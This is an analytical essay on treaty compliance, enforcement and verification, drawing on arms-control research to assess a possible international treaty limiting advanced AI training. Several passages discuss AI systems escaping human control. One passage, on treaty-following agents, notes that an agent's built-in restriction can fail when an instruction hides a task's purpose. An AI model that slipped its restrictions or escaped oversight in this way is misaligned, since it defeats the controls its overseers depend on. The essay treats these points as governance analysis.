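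Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply. They asked how a researcher would weigh Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopted the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, because it directs attention to the methods officials actually use.

Downs and colleagues accepted the finding of what they called the "managerial" school that compliance is generally good, but rejected its conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals. Its orchestras play about as few wrong notes in concerts as those in a rival district that kept its music budget, so she concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same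 way, states may comply with most treaties because they choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to consider a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do.

There is evidence for both sides. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) cites hundreds of infractions a year under the convention on trade in endangered species, and frequent seizures of banned CFCs by customs officers. Much of this is probably smuggling by private traders that governments may be unable to stop, which fits the managerial account. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution fits that account less well. Its text was clear and its members had enough time to meet their obligations, but members with greater political capacity did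 not comply better. The Soviet Union clearly violated the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately, since it ran a large, secret biological weapons programme while a member.

A treaty that stopped states from building the most valuable AI systems would require them to change their behavior far more than most treaties do, so the high rate of compliance with less demanding treaties is weak evidence that states would keep it. States could also break it unintentionally, because negotiators would struggle to define the forbidden systems precisely and a company could put its country in breach without the government knowing. If other states treated every such breach as deliberate cheating, they could destroy an agreement that all the governments wanted to keep.

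### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can fail even when states comply with it fully. According to Chayes and Chayes, members of the international whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the first study to combine decades of research on what treaties achieve. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

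Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

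In the five areas where treaties generally failed, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues over the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. The timing of the effects fits Chayes and Chayes better. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller ones from its ratification and none from its entry into force. Negotiation may therefore change behaviour more than legal obligation does, although governments that already plan to change may also be quicker to sign.

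The study is a weak guide to arms control between great powers because it left out bilateral treaties, including SALT, START and New START. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may appear ineffective because too few rigorous studies exist. It is also hard to measure the effect of a treaty that nearly every country has joined, like the Montreal Protocol, because few or no countries remain outside it for comparison.

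The combined results are also better evidence of how clearly studies detected an effect than of how much a treaty achieved. To compare effects on very different outcomes, the researchers converted them to z-statistics, which divide each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a z-statistic of 2, while an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 has a z-statistic of 5. The second effect counts for more, although it is a quarter of the size.

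The researchers' published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a test of enforcement, so the finding did not emerge only after they had tried many comparisons. The plan also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, however. States may be more willing to accept sanctions in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding sanctions to a different treaty might not improve it, and might drive away the states that most need restraining.

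### Retaliation, sanctions and lost trade

The simplest punishment for a breach is to stop complying as well. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes this as the usual response in arms control, and points out that it destroys the agreement it is supposed to protect. In a treaty with many members, it also harms those that have kept their word. Retaliation would be especially harmful under an AI treaty, because a state that resumed racing would add to a danger it also faces.

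States can choose whether to retaliate when another party breaks a treaty. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some Americans wanted to withdraw, but the United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles before the two countries settled the radar dispute in 1989. Egel and Vaynman argue that the consequences of cheating depend partly on how the other parties respond. The United States had time to negotiate because the radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, but waiting for years would not be safe if a rival were secretly building a superintelligence.

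Members could also pay an independent agency to audit them and fine cheaters, as McEvoy and Stranlund model. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 5, and that every country gains 1 from each country's cut. Cheating then saves 4, since the cheater also loses its own share of the benefit. If auditors check one member in five, the fine must be at least 20 to offset that saving. Paying for auditors also raises the number of members needed to make the treaty worthwhile, from five to six if each member pays 1.

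Powerful states are hard to punish. If a country exceeded its emissions limit, the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee could reduce its allowance for the next period. But a country could avoid this penalty by refusing to accept any limit for that period, and Canada avoided it by withdrawing from the protocol. An agency that could force the United States or China to pay a heavy fine would be close to the common power that Hobbes thought necessary to make people keep their agreements.

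Economic sanctions do not need such an agency, since other states can impose them directly. But sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each would rather leave the task to others. Trade restrictions are more credible when they benefit those who impose them, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the obvious restriction would be on chips. It would work better against a state that had never joined the treaty than against a member that had planned its breach, because the member could stockpile chips beforehand.

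### Referral to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks its inspection agreement to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. The Council ordered sanctions on Iran and made lifting them conditional on Iran's return to compliance. Egel and Vaynman regard this as an improvement on older arms control because it let other states punish Iran without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves.

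The veto greatly limits enforcement through the UN Security Council. The five permanent members can protect themselves and their friends, and they include the United States and China, the two states that an AI treaty most needs to bind. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto the suspension. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, although Russia and China rejected its legality.

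A similar rule for AI would let any permanent member trigger sanctions against another. In 1946, the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over such sanctions, and no permanent member has given up that veto since. Referral might still help stop smaller states from hosting developers who want to escape a treaty's limits.

### Sabotage and force

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage would deter a state from a breach that could give it a permanent advantage. States might begin with cyberattacks on a rival's project and, if those failed, fire missiles at its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrent already exists to some extent, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

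In the earlier example, sabotage reduces *w*, the chance that cheating wins a decisive lead. If that chance would otherwise be 80 percent, it falls below 58 percent when sabotage stops more than about 27 percent of attempts. So an imperfect threat of sabotage can still make compliance worthwhile for a sufficiently patient state.

Deciding when to sabotage a rival's AI project is much harder than deciding when to retaliate under nuclear deterrence. A government knows when nuclear weapons have hit its cities, but it has to carry out sabotage before the rival succeeds, when nobody may be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run. If it waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war between nuclear powers over a misunderstanding. The threat also gives each side a reason to hide and disperse its data centres, which would make later sabotage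 less effective.

A treaty could make it clearer when states might use force by defining which projects are forbidden and giving a suspected state a chance to explain itself. But using force can damage the inspections a treaty depends on. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme and left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

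### AI agents that obey treaties

Technical measures might prevent some breaches. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that follow instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. Developers would build this restriction into them, much as some companies already train their models to follow a written "constitution". The agents would interpret the treaty using the Vienna Convention's rules or the rulings of a special body. International law would treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deployed them.

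If the method worked, states could check how their rivals had built their AI agents instead of monitoring everything the agents did. The restrictions on the agents could include a ban on helping with forbidden AI research. The ban would become more valuable as agents did more of that research, because if a government wanted to cheat, its best researchers would refuse to help, as human officials sometimes do.

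A government could get around this by secretly using other agents without the restriction. Its rivals would have to make sure that none existed, which would bring back much of the intrusive monitoring that the proposal is meant to avoid. The article also leaves aside agents that private companies deploy. And a restriction that holds in testing may fail in an unfamiliar situation, or when an instruction hides the purpose of a task. Treaty-following agents therefore seem more likely to prevent the careless breaches that concern Chayes and Chayes than to stop a government determined to cheat.

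## Verification and the secrets it exposes

A government is less tempted to cheat when its partners will soon find out. In the repeated game described above, much less patient governments could keep their word when cheating was discovered after one year instead of ten. Treaty partners find out through verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are complying. An inspector with unlimited access could settle most doubts quickly, but states seldom grant it.

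In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals refuse to limit their arms because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military secrets, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. Armed forces took about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, and rivals that cut their forces in step could save money while keeping the same balance of power. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they refuse, because either side could prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspection.

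### How much detection a deal needs

In the model, one state may arm in secret. The other watches it and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the first state does not arm, and the watcher gives it better terms in their other disputes. If the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have the following meanings:

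- *δ* is the discount factor, as before.
- *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *k* is the cost of trying for one period.
- *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
- *V* is what it gets if the watcher catches it without them and the deal collapses.
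- *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value at stake minus what the two states would get if the deal collapsed.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left side is what the cheater risks. The watcher can offer a reward of at most *S*, because it would rather abandon the deal than give more. The cheater loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the watcher notices.

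Suppose *δ* is 0.95, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.1, *S* is 2 and *W* − *V* is 8. The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.66, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71*τ*, so the deal holds if *τ* is at least about 0.27. An attempt takes ten periods on average, and the watcher gets a new chance to detect it in each. At that minimum *τ*, a state that kept trying would get its weapons before anyone caught it only about 29 percent of the time.

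The share of cheating attempts the watcher must detect depends heavily on how fast and how useful cheating is. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent per period, the watcher needs to detect 68 percent of attempts. If the gain from new weapons falls from 8 to 4, detecting 5 percent is enough. A limit of a hundred warheads therefore needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides already have many.

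Once the chance that arming succeeds passes about 26 percent per period, even certain detection comes too late. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and arming takes many of them. This assumption is reasonable for battleships and missiles but may not hold for a technology with a very fast breakout.

### When inspectors learn too much

If rivals cannot monitor a state well enough from outside, it can let inspectors in. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. Katzke and Futerman describe this as the ideal, a check that reveals compliance "and nothing else". But real inspectors may also see where a base is weakly defended or how many missiles a factory makes. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

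Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter one state from cheating, but not so much that the other is tempted to exploit what it learns. These requirements can clash. Suppose the dispute in the example is worth 20 in total. In a conflict, the watcher would get 12 and the other state 6, so avoiding conflict preserves a surplus of 2. New weapons would raise the other state's conflict payoff from 6 to 14. Under the model's security condition, inspections can raise the watcher's conflict payoff from 12 to at most about 13.3.

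Suppose also that the watcher can detect 10 percent of attempts from outside. Each additional 10 percentage points of detection requires inspections that shift some of the conflict payoff from the inspected state to the watcher.

| Payoff shifted per 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
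| 0 | 27% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 30% | 62% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 34% | 36% | Barely |
| 1 | 49% | 23% | No |

The level of detection needed rises from the top of the table to the bottom because a state that inspections have weakened gains more from new weapons. In the last row, both states would prefer a deal to a conflict and neither is trying to deceive the other, but no inspection scheme satisfies both.

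How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Inspectors checking a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs would visit a small number of large plants. If producing the material were allowed and only turning it into bombs were banned, inspectors would have to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Verifying the second ban would expose far more secrets, even though both bans aim to prevent the same weapon.

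### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to verify that it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so American intelligence could not determine from outside whether Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still kept obstructing the inspectors, mainly at his palaces and the Special Security Office.

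That office concealed weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

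The evidence does not fully support Coe and Vaynman's view that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but the United States invaded the following March anyway. The case is better evidence about why Saddam obstructed the inspectors than about why the war began.

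Iran's present dispute with the IAEA's nuclear inspectors looks similar. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let it inspect. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" over the sites bombed in 2025. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. A government would keep inspectors out if it were hiding nuclear material or if it feared giving away targets, so the refusal alone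 does not show Iran's motive.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but it mattered little. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan decided to leave the treaties after political changes at home.

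The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have monitored such changes, as Allied supervisors had done in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, even though it had promised to defend France against a German attack. A minister spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

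A 1951 CIA report observed that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but American disclosures more damaging. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed most for underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban them.

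The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles come closest to a controlled comparison. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep count of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. In the second round, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the details of permitted ones. That approach led to the treaty of 1987.

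Both rounds involved the same states and weapons but different inspection plans, which fits the theory well. However, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed much else in Soviet policy, so the new inspection plan cannot fully explain the success.

Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who treats adequate verification as more a political choice than a technical one. In the test-ban debate, critics pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, though nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a ban could treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject it. Coe and Vaynman reply that such critics have influence only because inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would be dangerous. This is persuasive for critics who want a treaty they can trust, but those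 who want no treaty can suggest another way to cheat each time negotiators close off the last one.

### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets apart

Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces the difference to two features of a technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two uses. When distinguishability is low, a partner needs more information to detect cheating.

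Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. A technology tends to spread when it has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. When integration is high, inspectors looking at one thing will probably see others. Inspectors checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones could learn how many drones of all kinds the country could produce in wartime.

Vaynman and Volpe apply this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A few changed character over time, so the 24 technologies yield 29 episodes.

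| Military and civilian uses | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space systems since 1970. This is the "dead zone" for arms control. |

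Long-range missiles became easier to monitor without inspectors over the 1960s. Early in the decade, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. American satellites could photograph the sites but couldn't show what each rocket was for, so the United States demanded inspections, and a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union began putting missiles in underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground. By the time of SALT I, American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite photographs and no longer needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to better satellites than to the silos. Both probably helped, since sharper photographs are of little use when missiles and space rockets stand on identical pads.

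A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove that it was. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal sensitive information about other American space systems. Two later rounds of talks also failed.

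The pattern across the 29 episodes is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe judged both the features and the outcomes themselves, and the dead zone is based on five episodes. Some agreements may also be missing because states had little interest in them. The within-case evidence is stronger, because the same two superpowers agreed on missiles and failed to agree on satellites within a few years.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological verification

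Nuclear technology is hard to sort into civilian and military, but most of it stays in a few specialised places, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was under negotiation in 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors. They accepted inspections partly because these would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

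Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records against what they measure. The opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal the closing stock. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in a timely way, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

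Measurement error limits what an audit can prove. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the agency can measure it to within 1 percent, the agency cannot use the accounts alone to rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. So at large plants it also has to watch how material moves.

An audit of declared material can also miss a secret plant entirely, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme showed in 1991. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and access to more sites, including undeclared ones. States choose whether to accept it. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. It concluded for only 75 of these that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. (Comprehensive safeguards do not apply to the five recognised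 nuclear powers, part of the treaty's unequal bargain.)

Chemical weapons also have limited military use, but the civilian chemical industry is huge. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, production sites and relevant industrial plants, and the convention's agency, the OPCW, routinely inspects them. Chemical companies helped shape the rules so that inspections would protect their trade secrets.

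A member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" at any site, declared or not. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). This is close to the "anytime, anywhere" access that the superpowers rejected. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The threat of one may deter some cheating. Governments may also fear that a search will find nothing and that the accused state will demand one in return. Syria's undeclared bombs stayed hidden for years even though members could request these inspections.

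The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other parties to the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Outsiders learned the true scale of the Soviet programme from defectors, beginning in 1989.

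Members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues point to American concern about proprietary information, and Daley adds disputes over defensive research and export controls. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, so visitors looking for a weapon may see a company's most valuable process. American officials also argued that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat. In the terms of the earlier table, they thought the safe level of inspection was too low to be useful.

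Verification returned to the convention's agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group. By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had nearly agreed on what future discussions of verification might cover, but inspections remain far off. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last five working days are due to begin in Geneva on 7 December, as listed on UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

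### How often states accept oversight

Researchers at a two-day workshop in April 2026 used a database at Uppsala University to count how often states accept oversight in arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight. The others provide for consultation, self-reporting by states, or independent verification. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired.

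Wan and colleagues see the missing oversight as a political choice that makes agreements fragile. That is true of the Biological Weapons Convention but much less so of the interwar naval treaties, which had no inspectors because they didn't need them. The count also treats minor and major agreements alike. They include the SALT talks in their golden age of inspection, although the superpowers relied on satellites to check compliance with SALT I.

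The drop in agreements after the 1990s is harder to explain. Satellites and sensors kept improving, which should have made more agreements possible if technology were the main obstacle. The model does allow for a political explanation. When rivals think conflict is more likely, each has more reason to worry about how the other will use the secrets that verification exposes.

### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

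Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs that a system is for military use may lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armed forces and companies are also adopting AI for so many purposes that this access could expose much else. In a later essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that a state could convert some civilian systems to military use within hours. They call the idea of an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because nuclear inspectors could do their work without seeing the rest of a country's power.

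According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but researchers cannot yet identify a model's dangerous abilities from its internal workings in a way that all experts would accept. Centrifuges release uranium particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to count and cap a general-purpose technology as if it were a missile.

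These arguments are strong against a treaty that would allow civilian AI and ban military AI, but weaker against one on the development of the most capable systems. Training such a system takes thousands of advanced chips in a building that needs a lot of power and cooling, and Daley places these clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find them, and inspectors could monitor how operators use the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds ways to check them.

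States can also make a technology easier to inspect. The superpowers did this, mostly for other reasons, when they put their missiles in silos. In the essay for Kreps and colleagues, the leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military AI to use distinct hardware, isolated networks or special markers. This might help honest governments reassure one another, but a government that meant to cheat would leave the markers off, so its partners would still have to search its civilian systems.

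The dead zone is also a problematic prediction about AI because the history behind it contains no close precedent. Vaynman and Volpe left technologies such as electricity, which only improve other weapons, out of their list of 24 because states had little reason to limit them. They describe AI as an enabling technology of the same kind. But states might have much more reason to limit AI than electricity if they came to believe that AI could escape their control.

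In the first example above, such a belief would increase *S*, because both states would lose more if the deal collapsed. If *S* doubled to 4, the watcher would need to detect only 8 percent of attempts instead of 27. But if a secret lead in AI were also worth 20 to the cheater instead of 8, the requirement would rise to 42 percent. Governments afraid of an uncontrolled superintelligence could accept weaker verification, while governments that expected a decisive lead would demand stronger verification.

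Secrecy is the harder problem for AI. The same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and its records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power. Daley suggests that treaty designers make evidence of compliance separable from other information, and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that better technology can make the problem worse, because tools that help a state check an agreement can also help it spy. AI may be able to infer a great deal from a few power readings and chip records, so governments deciding what to share must consider what later systems could extract from the same data.

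A treaty could avoid one half of the dead zone by limiting every very large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to check only a run's size, not whether it was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have controlled tanks by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. That ban would have been easy to check, but it would have deprived their economies of cars, buses and lorries. Limiting all large training runs would be a much smaller sacrifice, since existing AI systems could stay in use, but it would still delay any benefits from new ones.

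## What a treaty on AI could limit and inspect

A treaty on AI could limit very large training runs, advanced chips, the measured capability of AI models, research into new methods, or uses of AI. Something is a good target for control if the danger cannot arise without it, inspectors can count it, a cheater would struggle to hide it, and nothing else can replace it.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come close to meeting all four. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, inspectors can weigh them, and producing them takes specialised plants. Nothing in AI meets all four quite as well.

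| Object | Necessary for the danger? | Countable? | Hard to hide? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, with current methods | Yes | In large clusters, but not in small ones | For now, since few companies can make them |
| Training compute | Yes, but the amount needed keeps falling | Yes, with access to the chips | Only where inspectors monitor the chips | Partly, by better algorithms |
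| Measured capability | Yes | Partly, since scores depend on the test | No, because a developer can keep a model secret or make it score badly | Yes |
| Research | Yes | No | No | Partly, since different methods can lead to the same ability |
| Uses | For misuse, but not for loss of control | Rarely | No | Often |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. It tracks the danger more closely than a count of chips does, because a country can own many chips and use them only to run existing models. The research group Epoch AI also points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that developers allocate training compute before training starts and that auditors can check it afterwards.

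Governments' real concern is what an AI model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Bans on particular uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, could prevent some disasters, but they would not help if a superintelligence escaped control in the laboratory before anyone used it.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that combines several of these limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these main rules:

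- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility.
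- Members must stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

People could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The draft defines training broadly, so a developer could not avoid the limits by calling part of the work "fine-tuning".

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. This raises the question of whether two states may decide for everyone else without their consent. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The technical body's director could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

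Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement. They could start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state or group that still pursued superintelligence, then disrupt the project by other means. Under the draft, members would presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge intentions, but members could mistake a company's miscalculation for such an attempt. A dispute process is meant to prevent unnecessary action in these cases.

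Scher and colleagues want a halt because they do not expect developers to learn how to make AI reliably pursue what people want, known as the alignment problem, before someone builds a superintelligence. Engineers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not by writing its goals line by line, and nobody can say with confidence why a model made a particular choice. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction from any other technology.

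The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. An agreed threshold would at least make violations recognisable. But it would not give states the same incentive to keep their word that the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had when they knew where catastrophe began, because crossing a negotiated threshold does not itself cause a disaster.

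They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because after that inspectors would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones. They doubt that the United States could achieve much alone, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of a unilateral pause.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing sensitive information, and give governments powers they could abuse. The halt might last decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

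### How long a forbidden run would take

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that the draft uses. Real training runs achieve perhaps half of that, or 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about two weeks (1.25 million seconds) to reach 10²² FLOP. The table gives the times for larger clusters and larger runs.

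| Number of chips | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

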